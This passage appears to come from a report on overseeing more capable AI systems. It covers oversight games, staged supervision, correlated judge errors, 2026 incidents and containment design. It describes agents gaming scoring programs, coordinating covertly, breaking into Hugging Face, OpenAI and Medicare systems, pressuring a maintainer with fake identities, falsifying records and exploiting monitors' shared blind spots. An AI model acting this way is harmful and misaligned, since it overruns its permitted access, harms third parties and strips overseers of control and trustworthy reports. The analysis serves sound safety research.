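Chess ratings use the same formula. The overseer wins half the time at equal ratings, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9.1% of the time when it is 400 points behind. This is Tullock's contest function with m = 1, with ratings in place of spending. Being 400 points behind gives the same odds as being outspent ten to one.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They concede that this measure is imperfect, partly because people may prefer an answer for reasons other than its intelligence.

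They expected general capability to affect skill at a game in three phases. At first a model is too weak to play at all, so a small improvement in general capability makes no difference. Once it understands the game, its skill rises with its capability. Finally it plays as well as anyone can, and more capability is useless. As a formula, if g is a model's general rating, its rating at the game is

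- E_1 when g is below g_1, the point where improvement begins;
- E_1 + α(g − g_1) when g is between g_1 and g_2;
- E_2 when g is above g_2, the point where improvement ends.

The slope α is the number of points a model gains at the game for each point of general capability.

A counting game shows all three phases. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play it. The weakest models wrote poor programs, and the programs improved with better models until the models found the perfect strategy, which is to bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. A superintelligence couldn't improve on that strategy, so an overseer that knows it does no worse as its opponent gets smarter.

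### The four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that more closely resemble real oversight. The last column of the table shows the estimated rate at which oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | How more general capability affects the overseer | How it affects the other side | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
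|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Improves | Little change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Improves | Improves, but less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains a deliberate hidden flaw | Improves slightly | Improves a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Improves | Little change | 9.4% |

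The success rates look low, and the 51.7% for Debate is even weaker than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. But judges did improve with general capability, while debaters didn't become harder to judge. The same pattern held on two of the three other question sets tested. The study extends the 2024 experiments, which compared far fewer judges.

In Backdoor Code, the more capable models did better because they were better at producing a hidden flaw that worked. Unexpectedly, their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The steep improvement therefore reflects programming ability more than skill at deception. Even the strongest models won barely more than half their games against the weakest reviewers.

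Engels and colleagues projected all the success rates by fitting lines to the ratings and extending them, not by counting actual games. They assumed that skill never levels off and that people use the best number of intermediate overseers. The most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 points lies outside the data. The most capable was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and nobody knows whether the same lines fit the much more capable models that came later.

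### Supervision in stages

People overseeing a model far more capable than themselves could work in stages. They would check a model slightly more capable than they are, use it to check a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with chess puzzles, using two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest. The largest model recovered much more of the performance gap than when it learned directly from the smallest. But stages helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

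Engels and colleagues worked out when stages should help. In the simplest case, both slopes are 1, so a model that gains 100 points of general capability also gains 100 points at the game, whichever side it plays. Let G be the total gap in general capability, n the number of equal stages, and A the overseer's lead at the game over a system of equal general capability. In each stage, the overseer trails by G/n − A points. Oversight succeeds only if every stage does, so its overall chance is

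[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A) / 400))]^n.

Here are the results for a total gap of 400 points.

| Stages | The task favours neither side (A = 0) | The task favours the overseer (A = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If the task favours neither side, adding stages of oversight lowers the chance of success. With one stage, the overseer trails by 400 points and has a 9.1% chance. With two stages, each overseer trails by 200 points and has a 24% chance, but both have to succeed, which happens 5.8% of the time.

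If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, which cancels the gap in general capability, a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 57.7% of the time. A third stage lowers the overall chance of success because it adds another opportunity to fail.

Intermediate supervisors therefore help only when the task gives the overseer a large enough advantage. With a 400-point gap, two stages of oversight work better than one only if this advantage, A, is more than about 174 points. An overseer with that advantage would beat a system of equal general capability 73% of the time.

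The result changes if capability helps one side more than the other. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, it helped overseers more, so later overseers in the chain have a bigger advantage and the best number of stages rises with the total gap. In Backdoor Code, it helped the systems being overseen more, so two stages are best for a limited range of gaps and a single stage is best beyond that.

The formula also assumes that the stages are independent. But an intermediate model that passes its own check while hiding an aim its developers didn't intend might then approve a more capable successor with the same aim, and every later check would be worthless. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be connected in ways that raise or lower the overall risk.

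Lasting control would require all of this to work again for every new system. If each round of oversight had a 10% chance of permanent failure, people would be more likely than not to have lost control by the seventh round.

### Overseers with the same blind spots

AI developers already use language models to grade other models and to produce their training data. The more capable models might overlook mistakes that they also make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap.

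Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% in total. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they have covered half the distance between 82% and 100%, and their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

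Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for how confident each model was.

The researchers then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without giving them an answer key. The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy, and the judges also favoured similar models from other companies.

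Similarity also mattered when weak models trained strong ones. In 180 training runs, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model gained more when its supervisor made different mistakes. The average results also explain part of the surprise in Burns's experiments:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
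| Strong model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The strong model recovered about 46% of the gap, close to Burns's figure for language tasks. But the supervisor, though less capable in general, was better than the strong model at these tasks to begin with, because it had already trained on correct answers. The supervisor even got some questions right that the strong model got wrong after training on correct answers. When the strong model was trained by the supervisor instead, it got 42% of those questions right. People may have no such advantage over a superintelligence at the tasks they most need to check.

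Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, adding more AI judges will catch fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. Three judges that each miss 10% of serious errors would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they had identical blind spots.

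The evidence for these effects is correlational, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable. Goel's team measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so the overlap might be smaller in longer tasks, where models can go wrong in many more ways.

### Known answers, role-play and real deception

Researchers need an answer key to measure oversight, so they choose questions that people can already answer. The child who inherits a company has no such key when he chooses a manager. The large models in these experiments had also learned from human writing that contains many answers to similar questions, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made it too easy to bring out what the models knew. A superhuman model might have worked out things that no person has written down. It might also predict what people will approve of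 much better than today's models predict a smaller model's mistakes, which would make it more likely to learn to please its supervisors than to be right.

The strong models may also have been unusually cooperative, since a model trained on a weaker model's answers has no evident reason to mislead it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that the strong and weak models in its experiments differ only in size, and that strong models may also deceive weak supervisors. A system that wanted to hide its abilities could deliberately do badly in training. The share of the gap recovered would then depend on its willingness to perform well as well as on its knowledge.

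Engels's games include opponents that try to deceive, but only because the researchers told them to. In Wargames, a third language model decided what happened in the story and whether the AI escaped. It kept using stock characters. Dr Anya Sharma, a scientist whom the AI tried to manipulate, appeared in 12% of the games. The overseers' low success rate might therefore reflect how language models write stories about escaping AI systems more than how a real escape would go. Also, a model that can describe a clever escape may be unable to carry it out.

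*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes "AI control" research as work on safeguards that should hold even if the system is actively trying to subvert them. To test such safeguards, researchers have to create a realistic opponent, but a model that acts hostile on request may be easier to catch than one with hostile aims of its own.

Wen's agents are a small example of AI systems getting round their overseers without being told to. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they received scores from a scoring program. Some submitted both possible answers to a question in turn and kept whichever raised their score. Others trained models repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak supervisor.

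None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Even a limit on the number of submissions had little effect unless it was very strict, because the agents used their submissions more carefully.

The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. Wen and colleagues expect methods that are hard to check if developers reward such agents only for results. They suggest also training the agents to produce work that people can follow.

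## Recorded incidents of small actors harming large systems

Wen's agents did no damage outside their experiment, but small programs were damaging real organisations long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He apparently meant no harm, but a design mistake made it copy itself onto the same machines repeatedly. It slowed or stopped several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, and administrators took days to remove it.

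Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was about half a megabyte of code. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz run at damaging speeds, and probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Iran replaced them. Stuxnet's makers weren't weak, since most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Morris is a better example of a weaker party, because he had far fewer resources than the universities and laboratories whose computers his program disabled. Stuxnet did control the centrifuges temporarily, but neither program gave its makers lasting control.

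### Five cases from the summer of 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without being asked to. The fullest accounts come mostly from the organisations that ran the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face and another on OpenAI's own research network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which agents targeted strangers on the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

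In the first four cases, the agents were taking tests of hacking skill. In such a test, a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the testers switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what it can do. The models included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent in the Medicare case was only looking up figures on medical spending.

| Target | Who acted | What they reached | Outcome | How long | Who noticed first | How it ended |
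|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 700 OpenAI agents | 41 servers, administrator-level access, credentials and limited private data | Harm and redirection | About two and a half days, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Many agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion |
| OpenAI's research network | OpenAI agents | A software server and later a research cluster | Disabling and redirection | Nine days from 26 June, and again from 13 to 20 July | OpenAI, after missing earlier signs | OpenAI shut the agents out and rebuilt the systems |
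| Three unnamed organisations | Three Claude models, in six test runs | Credentials, several hundred database rows, and 15 computers that ran a malicious software package | Harm and redirection | About an hour for the package | Anthropic, in a review in July | One model stopped unprompted; a software registry removed the package |
| A public software project and other strangers | Mythos 5 agents and one GPT-5.6 Sol agent | Contact with real people; the most serious attempts failed | Attempted redirection, with no evidence of harm | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |
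| Medicare statistics portal | One OpenAI agent | Non-public data and program files, but apparently no patient records | Harm and brief redirection | Early morning of 19 June | OpenAI, in a review, by 12 August | OpenAI found no sign of continuing access and told the agency in September |

### How 700 agents joined one attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed examination of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

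Most of these agents had a task that nobody could complete within the rules. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. So the agents looked for a way to cheat that would work for all of them.

They quickly worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they expected the scoring program to check for cheating and reject answers that came from it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

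One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others recruited agents for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined. Some recognised that it was outside their task and wrong, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

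Cortés also built up his force by recruiting, but he had to bargain with people who had their own reasons to fight. About 95% of the agents here were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. This supports the worry that copies of one model can coordinate easily, although these copies also interfered with each other and ignored requests to stop.

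### In what respect the agents were weaker

The agents had no legal authority and almost no money. During one of the break-ins, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and failed. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and Hugging Face both had security staff, property and the law on their side. But seven hundred OpenAI agents worked day and night, using computing power that OpenAI supplied, and they may well have outnumbered the people defending Hugging Face.

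The Hugging Face attack also required skill. The agents found previously unknown flaws and, according to OpenAI's technical account, went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They were probably better at this work than most of the people who might have stopped them.

The other break-ins needed much less skill. Anthropic's models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). In these cases the agents only had to beat the defences at one neglected entry point. One Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company, much as the weakest-link model predicts.

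People stopped the agents in AISI's tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer was suspicious and refused, and a member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code only on an isolated system. AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people in experiments, but a maintainer has more reason to distrust strangers than a paid participant does. AISI warns that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on somebody being alert.

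### Harm without a hostile aim

None of these agents seems to have been trying to gain power. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. It had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment. The models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best,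 but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

AISI's results are more worrying. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and was the agent in nine of the ten runs where they happened. Those nine were about a fifth of its 43 runs. Errors in some tasks made them seem impossible to complete within the rules, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to leave real people alone. It can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

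Motive may not matter much to the question of whether a weaker agent can attack a more powerful one. If an agent steals a company's credentials, the company is harmed just as much if the agent thought it was taking a test. But these agents were trying to finish a task, so their behaviour is little evidence of how hard they would have fought to keep what they had taken.

### Who noticed, and what stopped the agents

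Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, some of its staff saw agents using a message board. On 27 June an alert led responders to the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI removed their access and repaired the damage. It restarted the tests on 7 July, before the people in charge of the response understood what the message board meant. Agents broke into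 Hugging Face four days later.

It is hard to say how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped by 13 July partly because many agents' runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator they could identify. The intrusion had also produced nothing useful about the scoring program. If the agents had had more time or found what they wanted, the attack might have been harder to stop.

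The incident that came closest to lasting control happened inside OpenAI. For nine days from 26 June, agents had administrator-level access to a server that supplied them with software, and they overloaded and crashed it. Agents regained that access on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained it again, using material that earlier agents had left behind, and went on to take over a research cluster. In AISI's tests, later agents also reused accounts that an earlier one had set up. An attacker can therefore keep its access for longer than any one of its agents runs.

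Stuart Russell has described these events as a significant loss of control in which agents took over a large part of OpenAI (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The description fits 19 July but not the following days. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. By the next day it had disabled the places where the agents left messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. AISI took about an hour to stop its agents. Both organisations could stop the agents because they controlled the computers the agents ran on.

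The agents' operators had more trouble noticing the problem than stopping it, and the targets sometimes noticed nothing. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found all three only in July, when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's announcement. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had detected the intrusion. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after recording it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. Kwon agreed that without this email the breach might never have come to light.

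### Pauses in testing and training

The organisations responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI locked away the main model and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that in September it paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Kwon said that the company now used a low double-digit percentage of its computing power for alignment work. OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search old records for further incidents.

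Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AISI withdrew its staff's access to the most capable models. It plans to monitor such tests while they run and to allow internet access only when someone has justified it.

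Pausing sets a company back in a race, so the pauses are some evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously. They are weaker evidence that the problem was under control when work resumed, because OpenAI had also stopped and repaired its systems on 5 July and then wrongly judged that it was safe to restart. Each organisation also decided for itself when to resume work.

### Chatbot personas that users spread

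A chatbot can talk to a willing user for months, whereas AISI's agent had only a few days to win over a suspicious stranger. In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong, based largely on Reddit posts by people who had held long, intense conversations with a chatbot, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot had taken on a persona that often had its own name, claimed to be conscious and talked in mystical terms about spirals.

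Some of these users then published material on the persona's behalf, including manifestos and appeals for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez called such personas parasitic because they seemed to spread in ways that harmed their users. Like a virus, a persona could do this without having a plan.

By the standard biologists use for host manipulation, the evidence is weak. Lopez looked for people who were publicly promoting a persona, so her collection misses users who met a similar persona and closed the window, and nobody knows how many there were. Many of the people she described already had an interest in mysticism or a history of drug use or mental illness, and they may have led the chatbot towards the persona at least as much as it led them. Her collection also can't show how often a seed works when a stranger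 tries it.

If Lopez is right, the personas redirected some vulnerable people, which is serious for those people and their families. But the personas didn't gain control of OpenAI, the company that ran them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days when users complained, and retired it in February 2026. Many who complained liked the model for other reasons, so its return is poor evidence that the personas had power.

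### What incident reports leave out

Successful intrusions are more likely than failed ones to become public, and an organisation that blocks an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it. A single case can also involve many attempts. In an October incident, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and confidential test records. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the staff received 487 messages, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian site's summary of the two organisations' accounts. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini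 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

Companies may also disclose cases in which no attempt was made. On 18 November OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Because companies differ in what they look for and what they publish, counting the public cases does not give a reliable rate.

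The two best sets of figures are hard to compare. AISI found that agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%, which is nearly 2,000 times lower. But AISI gave every agent open internet access and counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a much wider range of tests. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary use with the normal safeguards on.

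The number of reported incidents is still growing. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. That month it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the state's account, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

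Much of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures. They know the most about what happened, but they also have reputations and lawsuits to consider. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, OpenAI revealed in a later apology that its agents had also accessed other Australian services, including a health reporting system in Victoria.

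Outside investigators can correct some of this, but METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI's offices for their inquiry. OpenAI agreed the scope, selected the records and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. The inquiry did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. METR thinks a full investigation should cover both questions, The Decoder reports.

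The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found several of its mistakes late, expect that others remain, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, though only in small and obvious tests that the investigators could spot. People overseeing a more capable system would have the same difficulty if they needed a similar system to work out what it had done.

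People can also blame AI for things it didn't do. After computer failures at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug.

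One of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a botnet would come much closer to lasting control than anything in the 2026 cases, where the agents ran mainly on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. It would run on millions of other people's machines, and no single company could shut it down.

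## Consequences for the design of oversight and containment

A botnet like the one Amodei describes would be hard to switch off, so most of the protection against it has to be in place beforehand. If an attacker with few resources can do serious harm, designers should reduce what it can attack. People who want to govern a system more capable than themselves should give it work they can check and powers they can take back.

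### Fewer entry points and smaller losses

Removing an entry point is often easier than strengthening it. In the earlier example of 500 entry points, closing all but 50 would lower the chance of a break-in from 99% to 39%. An unused account, for example, adds risk without any benefit.

Cutting connections between computers limits the damage after a break-in. Suppose 100 computers each have a 1% chance of being taken over by an attacker. If they are connected so that an attacker who takes over one can take over all of them, the organisation loses an average of 63 computers. If it divides them into ten groups of ten, the average loss drops to just under ten, although the chance of losing at least one is still 63%. This works only if the barriers between the groups hold.

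Security engineers recommend "least privilege", which means giving a program or an employee only the access the current task requires. A program that draws weekly sales charts needs to read the sales records, but it doesn't need to change them or send email. Temporary permissions are safer than permanent ones because a stolen password is useless once it has expired.

OpenAI made several changes of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. It reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated untrusted code more strongly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, it had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

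Designers shouldn't relax these precautions just because a system is small or weak. The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor Go player, and Anthropic's models used basic techniques to break into companies. In August, OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious training runs and tests applied only to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Starting with more capable models is sensible when monitoring is expensive, but a weaker model with an administrator's password may do more harm than a stronger one without it.

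The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents don't necessarily count as high-risk under the Act, and that most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. Lawmakers have delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent's risks can change as soon as a user connects it to a bank account.

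### Work that people can check

A hospital rota for 200 nurses is hard to write but easy to check. A simple program can confirm that every shift has enough staff and that nobody works a morning shift straight after a night shift. Even if an AI system is far better at writing rotas than any manager, the hospital can still reject a bad rota. However, the manager has to think of the right rules. If none of them covers fairness, the system might give most of the Christmas shifts to the nurses who complain least.

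An overseer can also make an AI system's answer easier to check by changing her request. She may be unable to tell whether the system is right when it says a program is secure, but if she asks it for a working attack, she can try the attack on a test copy. As Kang and Kim showed, however, a failed attack doesn't prove that the program is secure.

Limits on size and speed can cap a loss even when the overseer doesn't understand what the system is doing. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. It can pay at most £200 at a time and make at most 60 payments an hour, and staff need up to two hours to notice a problem and stop it. The most it can wrongly pay out in that time is

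£200 × 60 × 2 = £24,000.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the possible loss. The agent's intelligence isn't in the formula, so the cap holds even for a very capable agent, provided that the bank enforces the limits, the agent can't change them, and staff notice within two hours. But the cap covers only payments, so it doesn't help if the agent emails the customer list to a stranger.

### Several checks in a row

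Designers usually add further checks in case one fails, an approach called defence in depth. Song and colleagues organised their 2025 research priorities around it, covering how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control those systems after release.

If three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and any one of them can stop an action, only 0.1% get past all three. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training data of all three. A fifth of 10% is 2%, so all three checks fail together on 2% of dangerous actions. On the other 98%, each check independently misses about 8.2%. The total share that gets through is

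0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%.

That is roughly 20 times as many as before, although each check is as good as it was. Nuclear engineers have used this method, called the beta-factor model, since the 1970s. The model also shows what a fourth check would add.

| Checks | Dangerous actions that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks that share a fifth of their misses | 2.05% |
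| The same three, plus a fourth with the same blind spot | 2.00% |
| The same three, plus an independent check that misses half of dangerous actions | 1.03% |
| The same three, plus an independent check that misses a tenth | 0.21% |

Adding another copy of the same check barely reduces the total, and no number of copies would bring it below 2%, but adding a mediocre check of a different kind halves it. Nobody knows how large the shared part is for real AI overseers. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the shared part could be large when every check is a language model.

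These figures also hold only if dangerous actions are accidents. A misaligned system that discovered the shared blind spot could use it every time, and the three checks would then catch nothing.

Checks are most likely to fail independently if they rely on different evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. The reviewer models and investigative agents may share blind spots because both read what the model wrote, while the probes use different evidence.

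However, these layers don't work like the checks in the table. The probes pass on whatever looks suspicious, and the later layers then decide whether it needs attention. If the probes miss 10% of dangerous actions, and each later layer wrongly dismisses 10% of what reaches it, the three together catch only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

Together they miss 27%, far more than any one of them would miss alone, but this arrangement produces fewer false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for monitoring with "high recall", which means it should miss very little. A chain of this kind needs high recall at every layer.

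Checks that look at one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a series of harmless steps. A £190 payment looks normal on its own, even if it is the fortieth to the same stranger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

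### Protecting the overseer

A system can also get past oversight by persuading the overseer. If she alone can approve an action, the system doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed. Overseers could therefore ask for short answers in a fixed form, with evidence they can look up themselves. For dangerous decisions, they could require the agreement of a second person who hasn't talked to the system and whom the system didn't choose. It would also help if the two people had different backgrounds and sources of information, much as Del Giudice suggests that differences between animals protect them from parasites.

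AI overseers can also be manipulated. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic tried again with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The Journal's Joanna Stern described how a colleague forged board minutes suspending the CEO agent's powers. Both agents eventually accepted the minutes.

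An overseer also needs reliable records. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. They also recommend hiding a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, from automated graders. If graders punished bad intentions in that reasoning, the model might learn to leave them out and still act on them.

### Stopping a system and undoing what it did

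*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Noticing a problem and deciding to give the order take much longer. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

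Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, the process could take even longer. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. Together these steps could take an hour, about the time in which Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 computers.

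OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left staff plenty of time to act. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran this test, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor.

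An alert also has to lead to a decision. In June, OpenAI's staff responded to an alert and let the test continue. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a priority alert in time, but that wouldn't have helped in June because staff did answer.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, works for things the overseer owns, such as code, a database or a model. A company can restore a customer list that an agent deleted, but if the agent published the list, restoring the database doesn't help. A refund can correct most wrong payments, but no one can recall a pathogen after its release.

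The saved state may also contain the problem. If an intruder gets in on Monday and staff notice on Friday, restoring Thursday's backup brings the intruder back. Similarly, shutdown stops only the copies of a system that the overseer controls.

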